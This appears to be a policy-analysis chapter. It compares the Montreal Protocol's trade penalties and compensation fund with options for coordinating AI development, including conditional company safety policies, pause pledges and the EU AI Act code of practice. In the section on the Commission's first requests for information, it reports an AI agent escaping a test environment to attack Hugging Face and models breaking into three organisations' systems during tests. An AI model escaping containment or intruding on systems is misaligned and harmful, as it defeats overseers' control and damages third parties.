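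### The ban on trade with outsiders

Article 4 sets out the treaty's non-member restrictions, which are trade or supply penalties that members apply to those who stay outside. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. They then had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and ban imports of those from non-members. Within five years they had to decide whether it was feasible to ban goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Such a ban could have covered much of the electronics trade.

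The rules on exports were looser at first. From 1993, developing-country members would have been barred from selling the chemicals to countries outside the treaty. Industrial countries could still have done so, but the exports would have counted as their own consumption and used up part of their allowance. In 1990, before these rules took effect, members replaced them with a ban on all members' exports to non-members.

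An exemption allowed members to accept imports from a non-member if they found that it was fully meeting the treaty's limits and it had supplied the data to prove it. This matters for any state that is willing to comply but not to sign.

### Ten more years for developing countries

A developing country that consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person a year could delay each cut by ten years, as long as it stayed under that ceiling. For China, with 1.1 billion people, the ceiling was about 330,000 tonnes a year. All the developing-country members together consumed roughly 150,000 tonnes in 1992, judging from figures the chairman of the treaty's fund gave that year.

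The concession was so generous that it endangered the treaty. Pfluger cites projections that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double the world's 1986 production of CFCs even if all four countries followed the rules. The concession still did not bring in China or India, because it postponed their costs but did not pay for any of them.

The protocol made a smaller allowance for factories under construction. An industrial country could add their output to its 1986 baseline if it had contracted for them before the treaty's signing and provided for them in its laws before 1987, and if it finished them by the end of 1990. The clause suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new plants. The deadlines for contracts and laws had passed by the time governments signed, so nobody could start a factory to claim the exemption.

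### The fund agreed in London

In 1989 China proposed that industrial countries pay for its switch to substitutes. The members accepted a version of this in London in June 1990, when they also agreed to end CFC production in industrial countries by 2000. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Decision II/8* says the new fund would meet "all agreed incremental costs" of developing-country members. These are the extra costs of complying, minus any savings. If a factory spent $2 million on new equipment and saved $500,000 as a result, the fund could pay $1.5 million.

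UNEP's *Annex IV* lists the costs that qualified for funding, including converting factories, closing them early, retraining workers and paying for patents and royalties. Industrial countries had refused to require companies to license substitutes, so some of the money meant for developing countries could go to companies such as DuPont.

The fund's size depended on which countries joined. According to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990), it started at $160 million for 1991 to 1993, a quarter of it from the United States, and could rise by up to $80 million "when more countries become Parties". The clause did not name these countries, but UNEP's director, Mostafa Tolba, had just reminded the meeting that two of the countries that had not joined held over a third of humanity. Britain also made its pledge conditional, offering at least $9 million,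 or $15 million if other major consumers joined.

The Chinese and Indian delegates said in London that they would recommend the amended treaty to their governments. Both countries joined later, although Pfluger treats the London statement as the moment they signed. China deposited its accession on 14 June 1991, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1991), and members raised the fund to $200 million that month. India acceded on 19 June 1992, and its environment minister presided over the members' annual meeting that November.

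China and India also obtained terms that in effect made developing countries' commitments to cut conditional on receiving the promised help. The London amendment states that these countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation" of the funding and the transfer of technology. A country that could not comply because the help had not arrived could notify the other members, and they could not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they had considered its case.

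They had reason to ask for this, since by June 1991 the fund had received $12.7 million of the roughly $53 million pledged for the year. In November 1992 its chairman complained that countries wishing to avoid payment should say so openly, according to UNEP's *Report of the 4th Meeting of the Parties* (1992). But the money did follow. The Multilateral Fund had a budget of $510 million for the next three years, and in 2023 members agreed to replenish it with about $1 billion, the largest replenishment up to then, as Refindustry's *MOP 35 decides to replenish of the Multilateral Fund* (2023) reports.

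### Trade bans or cheap substitutes?

The economist Scott Barrett gives much of the credit for drawing countries in to the trade restrictions, which made each country's choice depend on how many others had joined. Suppose there are ten equal countries, and trade with each of the others is worth 1 to a country. Joining costs 3, and members do not trade with outsiders. If two of the other nine are members, a country gets 2 − 3 = −1 by joining and 7 by staying out. If eight are members, it gets 8 − 3 = 5 by joining and 1 by staying out. The two choices are equal when six of the others are members, and each further member makes joining more attractive. Countries are more likely to reach that point if the treaty takes effect only once enough of them have joined.

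A trade ban also hurts the countries that impose it, so outsiders may doubt that members will enforce it. Barrett argues that members would have reason to, because CFC production could move to countries outside the treaty and undo the members' cuts. Members would then want to keep out the resulting goods to protect the ozone layer and their own companies. If the threat is believable, everyone joins and nobody has to carry it out. When China joined in 1991, one delegation said it looked forward to tearing up the articles on non-members.

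The rival explanation is that the treaty required little that countries would not have done anyway. In the late 1980s the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that compliance would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring benefits worth trillions of dollars, mostly from avoided skin cancer deaths. The agency expected benefits of more than $1 trillion even if the United States acted alone. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that many of the early cuts were consistent with countries following their own interests. By late 1992 the phase-out was running about three years ahead of the London schedule and costing much less than experts had estimated in 1989.

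Both accounts are probably right, but about different countries. The benefits explain why rich countries that expected substitutes from DuPont would cut CFCs and even pay others to do so, but not why China and India joined, since both cared more about growth and had refused the 1987 terms. Pfluger concludes that side payments mattered most to both, with the threat of trade sanctions second. The timing supports him, since the trade article was in the original text and the two governments held out until there was a fund. But the import bans began only in 1990 and the rules on products came later, so China and India were considering the fund just as the penalties began to take effect. China wanted to keep exporting refrigerators to members, while India, which had fewer reasons to join, seems to have needed both the money and the threat.

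### Climate clubs

In 2015 William Nordhaus, another economist, proposed applying the idea of penalising outsiders to climate policy. Members of his climate club would adopt a minimum carbon price and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He modelled 15 regions, each deciding whether to join, with carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a tonne and tariffs from zero to 10 per cent.

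Without a tariff, no club that made more than minimal cuts was stable. At the lower carbon prices, a tariff of a few per cent brought in most or all regions. At $100 a tonne, even the highest tariff could not bring in every region. This is because, if emission cuts rise in proportion to the carbon price, their total cost rises with the square of the price. Doubling the price then makes joining about four times as expensive, while the harm from a given tariff stays the same. A penalty large enough to enforce a mild limit may therefore be far too small for a strict one.

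Critics point out that a tariff on all goods would break existing trade rules, which Nordhaus acknowledged when he called for changing them. His model also leaves out retaliation. A large economy, or several acting together, could respond with their own tariffs and make the penalty expensive for members. Tariffs would also hurt poor countries, although they had contributed little to the problem. India made the same complaint about CFCs. Many governments cut emissions through regulation instead of a carbon price, so members would have to agree on what counts as an equivalent effort.

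The Montreal Protocol avoided much of this trouble by restricting trade only in the chemicals and goods connected with them. This tied the penalty clearly to the harm, but it worked because many of the goods countries wanted to sell contained CFCs.

### Chips without a substitute

Advanced chips are the closest thing in AI to a controlled chemical. Large training runs depend on them, and far fewer countries can make them than could make CFCs. Members of an agreement could refuse to sell chips to outsiders or buy AI services from them, much as the Montreal Protocol's members banned imports of refrigerators containing CFCs from non-members. These restrictions would give countries a reason to join only if joining ended them. Existing chip export controls do not depend on whether a country accepts limits on training, so they give it no reason to do so.

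Threatening to cut off supply would be less effective for chips than it was for CFCs. A country that depended on imported CFCs had to keep buying them to make new refrigerators and refill old ones, whereas a chip works for years after its sale, and a holdout that sees a ban coming can stockpile. Every tonne of CFCs that escapes does some damage, but the same chips can train a dangerous model or run a harmless one. A supply ban broad enough to stop the dangerous training would therefore block ordinary uses too, giving the holdout a strong reason to build its own chip industry.

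The entry threshold is easier to copy. Governments could require ratification by countries with two-thirds of the world's AI computing power, so that small states could not start the agreement alone or block it. But Montreal could begin without China because China then used few CFCs, and the extra tonnes it used did damage only gradually. If a single developer outside an AI agreement can build the model the others fear, waiting several years for it to join is much more dangerous.

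The same difference makes a ten-year exemption look reckless for AI, but the cap on the Protocol's exemption may be worth copying. Developers far behind the frontier could keep training up to a fixed level below it, as developing countries could use CFCs up to 0.3 kilograms per person. This would help a developer that wants to catch up with today's products, but not one that wants to lead.

Compensation is harder to arrange for limits on AI training. The London fund could calculate the cost of a new compressor or a retired factory. A frontier developer that accepts a cap gives up profits and influence that it may never have gained, and it has a strong incentive to exaggerate them. A government may not be willing to give up its position in AI development for any sum.

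AI differs most from CFCs in lacking a substitute. DuPont gave up CFCs for products that did the same job and earned more. Smaller or more specialised models might replace some uses of a frontier model, but developers want larger runs for abilities that those models lack, and no agreed design offers those abilities without the danger. Some companies could still gain from a limit, as DuPont did. A developer that can meet a safety condition more cheaply than its rivals would profit from a rule imposing that condition on everyone. Its rivals would probably suspect this, much as European chemical companies feared that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough when it called for limits in 1986. At first the European companies accepted only a cap high enough to let their output keep growing.

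## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

DuPont backed limits on CFCs only after American officials assured it that its European rivals would gain no advantage. Several AI companies have written similar conditions into their safety policies, which explain how they will test for and reduce the most serious risks from their models. A company may promise to strengthen its safeguards if its rivals do, or to keep them in place unless a rival neglects its own. The policies are voluntary, and the company that made the promise usually decides whether the condition has been met.

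### OpenAI's two clauses

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most valuable work, would become a race with no time for precautions. It said it would therefore stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that "comes close to building AGI before we do". OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

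The model by Armstrong and colleagues supports combining projects in this way. If one of the four fully hostile teams in the earlier example joins another, the chance of disaster falls from one half to one third. But that result assumes that nobody knows who is ahead, and OpenAI's promise depended on knowing. The promise also let OpenAI decide whether a rival was "value-aligned", and a company close to AGI itself would have a strong incentive to find fault with a rival's values.

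In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the clause, along with a cap on its shareholders' returns, as part of a structure meant to give it good incentives. The principles it published in April 2026 no longer included the promise, according to Euronews (2026). That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it that "makes people do crazy things". He proposed sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring, which is hard to reconcile with helping a single project finish first.

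OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has a clause that could loosen the company's safety requirements. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which explained the April 2025 revision, says OpenAI might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions for doing so. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared.

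Google DeepMind took a similar position in its 2025 Frontier Safety Framework. It recommended some protections to the whole industry because they do much less good unless every leading developer adopts them, and it warned that its own adoption might depend on what others did. Meta's 2025 framework depended on rivals in a less obvious way. It set risk thresholds by whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a Meta model is less likely to cross a threshold once a rival has released a model with the same dangerous ability.

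### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy required more capable models to meet higher AI Safety Levels, which are sets of safeguards. Anthropic wrote that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks.

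The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through the policy's versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023 the exception covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that it was likely to cause imminent global catastrophe. Under the much broader second version, of October 2024, Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protections. If it did so, it would also invest significantly in arguing for US government action.

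Holden Karnofsky helped devise such policies in 2023 with METR, which evaluates AI models, and later led Anthropic's rewrite of its policy. His *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) quotes METR's original advice on exceptions. A developer could keep scaling if it thought its rivals' scaling was unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted every other way to prevent the harm. But it would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe.

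On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the promise to pause. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, it will maintain its existing protections against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, but it lists protecting models from theft by the best-equipped attackers only as a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) notes that developers bound by a credible industry-wide regime would not need to guard their models against one another, so part of the expense of this security comes from the rivalry between them.

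Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was that the overall danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others moved forward with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) adds that governments had moved slowly and that no company could meet the highest security standard alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive as saying it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

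Another reason was that it turned out to be hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. In May 2025 Anthropic activated stronger safeguards because it could no longer show that its models gave little help towards biological weapons. Nine months later, after a large laboratory trial, it couldn't show that the danger was high either. Karnofsky also says that staff had a strong incentive to find that a model had not crossed one of the higher thresholds, because declaring that it had would have required a very costly pause. He felt this pressure, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

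### What Anthropic now promises about competitors

In an appendix to its new policy, Anthropic makes three promises that depend on what competitors do. Two apply when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model. Anthropic originally defined this as a model able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

The first commitment applies when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop such a model. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed to get one. This commitment lasts until Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed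 their precautions, and delay until it does. Under the third, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's better safeguard if it can do so at similar or lower cost, but it won't necessarily delay anything.

Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies in the most likely situation. Suppose that Anthropic has two close rivals, one careful and one reckless. One promise applies only if Anthropic has a significant lead, and the other only if all of its competitors are careful, so a single reckless developer can release Anthropic from both.

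Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a lead also ends when a rival catches up. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, that is when both developers slow down together, and this joint slowdown is why the leader can wait. Once a rival has caught up, Anthropic has to delay only if its competitors are already careful.

Anthropic has since clarified that it remains free to pause for other reasons. By July 2026, version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* stated that the company would "strongly consider" pausing even where none of the three promises applies. Like the rest of the appendix, this leaves the decision to Anthropic. The company also concedes in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

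### The dispute over the rewrite

Williams and Freund object that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They argue that a broken promise to pause would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators, while a pause would have shown that the company took the danger seriously and might have moved others to act. They expect much less reaction to a report in which Anthropic admits a risk is too high and explains why it is going ahead anyway. They also worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding anything in return.

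Karnofsky doubts that a pause would have had this effect. He thinks that while the evidence is unclear, people would mostly see a pause as a false alarm. He doesn't expect much from the exception either. If Anthropic kept the old promise and then invoked the exception when the promise became inconvenient, other developers would learn that they could scrap such commitments without alarming anyone. This supports changing the policy early and openly, but it also implies that the old promise would probably not have held.

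He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, because some companies close behind the leaders would treat a unilateral pause as an opportunity. But players in a prisoner's dilemma would also take advantage of a unilateral pause. His objection makes more sense if these companies would prefer a race even to a joint pause, as the sceptic does in the four-developer example.

Williams and Freund give the rewrite qualified support. They had never thought a pause likely, and they prefer honesty about constraints to promises a company won't keep. Anthropic must now publish regular reports on the risks of its models, including those it uses only internally. But they say that Anthropic still largely judges its own progress, and that if the problem is one of collective action, it should push harder for regulation.

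In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz questions Anthropic's "race to the top", its hope that rivals will copy its good practices. Anthropic has more influence over rivals when it leads, but staying in front also speeds up the race for capability. If even the best current practice is inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes, the result is faster development with safeguards that are still too weak.

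### How these promises work between two companies

Suppose companies A and B both score 8 out of 10 for their safeguards, and each has reserved the right to drop to its rival's level. Some safeguards are secret, so each company underestimates the other's score by 1 point. A thinks B is at 7 and drops to 7. B then thinks A is at 6 and drops to 6. A drops to 5, and they continue down to zero without either company breaking its policy or wanting to be less careful than the other.

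OpenAI's condition that it stay more protective than its rival can stop this slide, but only if the margin is at least as large as the error in judging the rival. If each company keeps 1 point above the level it sees, A thinks B is at 7 and stays at 8. But if each underestimates the other by 2 points, A drops to 7, B drops to 6, and the slide continues. OpenAI's test of overall risk might not help much, because each step looks small beside the danger the rival already seems to pose.

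The best defence of a loosening clause is that it also works as a threat. Suppose two companies, A and B, earn the payoffs from the four-developer example each month. Each gets 0 if both hold back and −1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 1 and the other gets −2. If both start by holding back and B then secretly races, B gains 1 a month until A finds out and races too, after which B loses 1 a month. Over a year, B comes out ahead only if A takes more than six months to respond.

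A tightening promise avoids this slide, but it may never take effect. If both companies are racing and each has promised to hold back once the other does, both can keep racing without breaking their promises. To end the race, A would have to stop first and accept −2 a month until B confirmed that A had stopped and then stopped too.

If confirmation takes one month, A loses 1 that month and, if B follows, gains 1 in each of the remaining eleven. A should go first even if it gives B a one-in-ten chance of following, as long as it can resume racing if B doesn't. If confirmation takes six months, A loses 6 and can gain at most 6, so it breaks even only if B is certain to follow. A company that expects one winner to take nearly everything may be unwilling to lose even the first month.

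If every frontier developer adopted Anthropic's promise about careful rivals, each could wait for strong evidence that the others were already careful. The promise about a clear lead partly solves this problem by making the leader go first, but it doesn't help when several companies are tied for the lead.

### Chief executives who would stop if others did

In September 2025 the activist Michaël Trazzi went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office. He wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that the company would stop developing frontier models if the other major developers stopped too.

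Hassabis came close to saying so at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause to let regulation and society catch up if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause too. "I think so", he replied, according to an extract from Robert Wright's newsletter in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). He added that he had always dreamed of scientific collaboration as AGI drew near. He was answering a hypothetical question about what he would advocate, and he did not commit Google, which owns DeepMind, to stopping anything.

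In July 2026 Hassabis proposed an American standards body that could make coordination easier. Developers would share new models with it up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that if the tests proved reliable, frontier models from every country could be required to pass them before being sold in the United States. A foreign developer that refused would lose access to the American market, much as CFC producers outside the Montreal Protocol lost market access. Semafor's *DeepMind’s Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reports that the leading developers could coordinate a slowdown if the body found major risks.

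In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that "we would stop" if the company ever came to believe that it could not build AI safely (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He did not make this conditional on what rivals do. The same day, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A pause in releases gives up sales but still allows training, so it is weaker evidence than a pause in training of what the company would do if stopping meant letting a rival build the better model.

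### What a usable pledge needs

To make a pledge that others could rely on, company A might promise to start no training run above 10²⁷ FLOP from 1 March, provided that companies B, C and D have made the same promise by 1 February and an independent inspector has confirmed that none has such a run under way. The pledge would last six months. If the inspector found a breach and the company responsible did not end it within 14 days, the others would be free to resume.

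A conditional promise needs to specify which rivals must join. Chang's question to Hassabis covered every big AI company in the world, so if Google made a promise on those terms, a single refusal would release it. A shorter list is easier to satisfy but leaves more rivals free to train. The companies could use a minimum-participation clause, which requires only enough signatories to make restraint worthwhile. They could also agree in advance how to add a newcomer that reaches the frontier.

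The trigger for such a policy should be an event that all the companies will recognise. Anthropic's difficulty with biological risk shows how long a company can remain unsure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. It is much easier to establish who has signed an agreement or how large a training run is, though the companies would have to lower the size threshold as algorithms improve.

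If all companies are due to stop on the same date, none has to go first. An earlier deadline for signing keeps a cautious company from waiting indefinitely for a reluctant one. Anthropic has set dates for publishing plans but has not set any for restraining its AI development. In October 2026 it set a target of 15 January 2027 for publishing a policy framework on the pace of AI development, and promised to explain if it decides not to publish (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*).

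Someone other than the companies has to confirm compliance. Embedded evaluators could do this. They are independent assessors with ongoing, employee-like access to a developer's systems and practices. They would need to report quickly, because delay increases what a company can gain by racing in secret and what it can lose by being the first to accept limits. The companies would also have to agree on terms without breaking competition law.

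The exit rule is the hardest part. If a company can leave whenever it suspects a rival, false alarms can end the agreement, as they drove the safeguards of A and B down to zero, but if leaving is too difficult, a cautious company won't sign. Requiring a confirmed breach and allowing time to correct it protects against mistakes, but gives a company that is cheating 14 more days of training. If a breach is small, the other companies could resume only runs of the same size, so that one violation doesn't release everyone from every limit.

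## The EU code of practice that Meta refused to sign

Companies can't change a law the way they can change their own safety policies, as Anthropic did in 2026. The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, and an optional code of practice gives them a recognised way to show they meet those duties. Most of the leading American developers signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, Elon Musk's xAI signed one of the three chapters, and the Chinese developers did not sign.

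### Duties that begin at 10²⁵ FLOP

Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, and most must also document the model for regulators and customers. The Act adds heavier duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning those that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has such abilities.

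The threshold does not cap training. A developer may train a model a hundred times over the threshold if it assesses and reduces the model's risks, secures the model and reports serious incidents. A provider can contest the classification, and the Commission can also designate models itself.

Guidelines from the European Commission (2025) set out what counts towards the threshold. If a developer generates 100 private samples of synthetic data and trains on the best 10, it must count the computation for all 100. It can leave out failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose abilities it distils into a smaller one. A developer could therefore use 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a parent, use another 5 × 10²⁴ to distil it and sell only the smaller model, which would fall below the threshold. The heavier duties would apply to that model only if the Commission designated it.

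The guidelines also accept estimates of training compute within 30 per cent of the true figure. A developer could report 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith for a run that used 1.04 × 10²⁵. This hardly matters when the threshold triggers paperwork and testing, but under a strict cap developers would dispute that margin.

### Who signed

Thirteen independent experts drafted the code with contributions from more than 1,400 participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers, while the safety and security chapter is for the few whose models pose systemic risk.

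Euronews reported 26 initial signatories on 1 August, among them Amazon, Google, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral also signed. By September 2026 the list on the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had 21 full signatories, including these seven companies.

Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced on 18 July that Meta would not sign. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes him as writing that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". He said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* adds that he expected it to slow AI progress in Europe and affect European companies.

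The Commission says the code creates no new duties. Kaplan's complaint still has some merit, because a code has to turn a general duty, such as reducing serious risks, into particular measures, and a company may believe it can meet the duty with less. The Commission also expects companies that refuse the code to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the code's. Refusing to sign therefore doesn't allow Meta to ignore the code's contents.

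Other companies shared some of Meta's concerns but signed anyway. Google warned in *We will sign the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Act and the code could slow Europe's development and use of AI, though it thought the final text was better than the first version. Mistral had joined other European companies in asking for a two-year delay to the Act, and it signed the code after the Commission refused.

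The US government also opposed the code. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reports that the government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) notes that the US commerce secretary had not ruled out further trade talks on what he called the EU's "attack on our tech companies". Washington's support may have made refusal look safer to Meta, but Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could have counted on it too.

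xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. According to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025), the company said that it supported AI safety but that other parts of the Act and the code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation", and it called the copyright terms an overreach. Because the code came in separate chapters, xAI could accept the safety measures without accepting the copyright ones. Negotiators of a training limit could copy this by keeping commercial disputes out of the part that concerns danger.

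TechInformed found no Chinese companies among the first signatories, and *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* names Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories. None of the three was on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026. One possible reason is that a company with few European customers would gain little from signing.

### What a signature is worth

The Act applies equally to companies that sign and companies that don't. Signing mainly changes how a company proves that it complies and how closely the Commission examines it.

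| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of compliance | Follows the code | Reports its own measures and explains why they are adequate |
| Supervision | The Commission concentrates on whether the company follows the code | The company may face more requests for information and for access to test its models |
| Fines | The Commission may reduce a fine because of commitments the company has carried out under the code | The company has no such commitments to cite |
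| First year | The Commission treats incomplete adherence as good faith | The company has no such promise, but the Commission cannot yet fine it |

A company that skips a chapter loses these advantages for the duties in that chapter, so xAI has to show in some other way that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. Signatories also belong to a taskforce that discusses how to apply the code. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, chairs the taskforce. Signing carries little long-term risk because a company can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

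Lawyers doubted that the code was really optional. Paul, Weiss, an American law firm, summed up the guidelines as "The Code is King" because non-signatories might face extra scrutiny. William Fry warned in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of a two-tier system in which signatories were protected for a year while non-signatories faced immediate legal risk.

The difference between signing and refusing was smaller in the first year than this suggests. The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them against anyone until 2 August 2026. Its guidelines say that it will then fine companies "who are not fully compliant on that date". A company that neglected its duties for most of the year but complied by the deadline would apparently escape a fine, whether or not it had signed.

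### More time for older models

Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring models already on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act. They do not have to retrain a model or make it unlearn material if that is impossible or disproportionately burdensome, but they must disclose and justify the omission. Companies preparing their first model with systemic risk also receive special consideration so that they can release it on time.

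The AI Act gave developers two extra years to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance, whether or not they had signed the code, but later models had to comply at once. This modernisation accommodation was easier to exploit than the Montreal Protocol's allowance for factories under construction, because the EU adopted the Act in 2024 and developers had time to release a model just before the deadline. Developers replace their leading models so often that two extra years may cover most of a model's useful life.

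The accommodation only delays documentation and safeguards for models that people can already use, so it does much less harm than letting developers finish one last large training run.

### The first requests for information

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models, require a company to reduce risks and fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that the Commission can test models before their release. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases, and that it is building its own secure testing facilities.

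The Commission used its new powers within weeks, sending its first requests for information in late August. In July an agent running on OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had confirmed them to Euractiv by the 26th.

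One set of requests covered how developers prevented people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators and how they monitored models after release. The other covered copyright and training data. Virkkunen later said that about ten companies had received the safety questions and about twenty the copyright ones, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The Commission also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

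Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that companies must answer, but if one ignores a request, the Commission can send another before imposing a fine. Mondaq lists a failure to respond among the breaches that can bring a fine, which makes the consequences sound more immediate. These were demands for evidence, and the Commission had not yet found that any recipient had broken the law.

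### Did the Commission treat refusers differently?

Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that the Commission at first named none of the recipients. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code, so signing it did not spare a company from formal questions.

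A company's conduct seems to have mattered more than whether it had signed the code. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had not questioned some providers because it was already in close dialogue with them. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal enquiries. Signatories may find it easier to maintain such a dialogue, but companies that refused to sign can also answer informal enquiries.

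The summer's incidents also make this first round of requests a poor test of the threat to supervise non-signatories more closely, because they gave the Commission good reason to question OpenAI and Anthropic whether or not the companies had signed. Meta did not immediately answer when Euractiv asked whether it had received a request, so the requests don't show whether its refusal to sign brought extra scrutiny.

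In September 2026, Meta was still missing from the European Commission's list of signatories, and xAI was still listed for the safety chapter alone. Meta did sign a different code that July, on labelling AI-generated content. Reinisch (2026), in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, presented this as a continuation of labelling work Meta had announced in February 2024. The Commission counted about 190 signatories to that code by the end of July. Meta therefore did not object to EU codes as such and was willing to sign one that suited work it was already doing.

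### Is refusal harmless or cheap?

One reassuring view is that Meta's refusal matters little because the law binds it anyway. The requests to Chinese companies support this view by showing that a developer can't avoid questions by staying out of the code. Mätzler writes that the AI Office expects companies either to sign or to comply with the code's three chapters in another way. Meta still has legal duties, though it may have gained some freedom in how it meets them.

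The opposite worry is that developers will learn they can refuse with very few consequences. For a year the Commission could not punish anyone, and older models have until 2027 to comply. The main penalty for refusing the code is closer supervision, and there is no evidence yet that Meta has received any. By the end of 2026, the reported enforcement consisted of requests for information, with no fines or recalls.

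Suppose meeting the Act's duties costs a developer €50 million a year and a breach would bring a €1 billion fine. Ignoring the duties pays only if the chance of a fine is below 5 per cent. In the first year that chance was zero, so a developer that put off complying until just before enforcement began could save most of the €50 million. Signatories and refusers had the same incentive to wait, because it came from the delay in enforcing the law, not from the optional code.

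For a company that refuses to sign but already meets its legal duties, extra supervision only takes up time spent answering questions. A company that is breaking the law has more to fear, because each request or test raises the chance that the Commission will find out. It may therefore prefer to sign the code and follow it loosely. For this reason, the Commission has to keep checking signatories as well.

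The reassuring view of the code is the stronger one, provided that the Commission enforces the Act. But it helps little with developers who refuse to limit their training. Meta rejected one way of proving that it takes precautions, and it remained free to train models of any size. A developer that rejected a cap on training would be refusing the restraint itself, and that refusal would be harmless only if the cap were backed by law.

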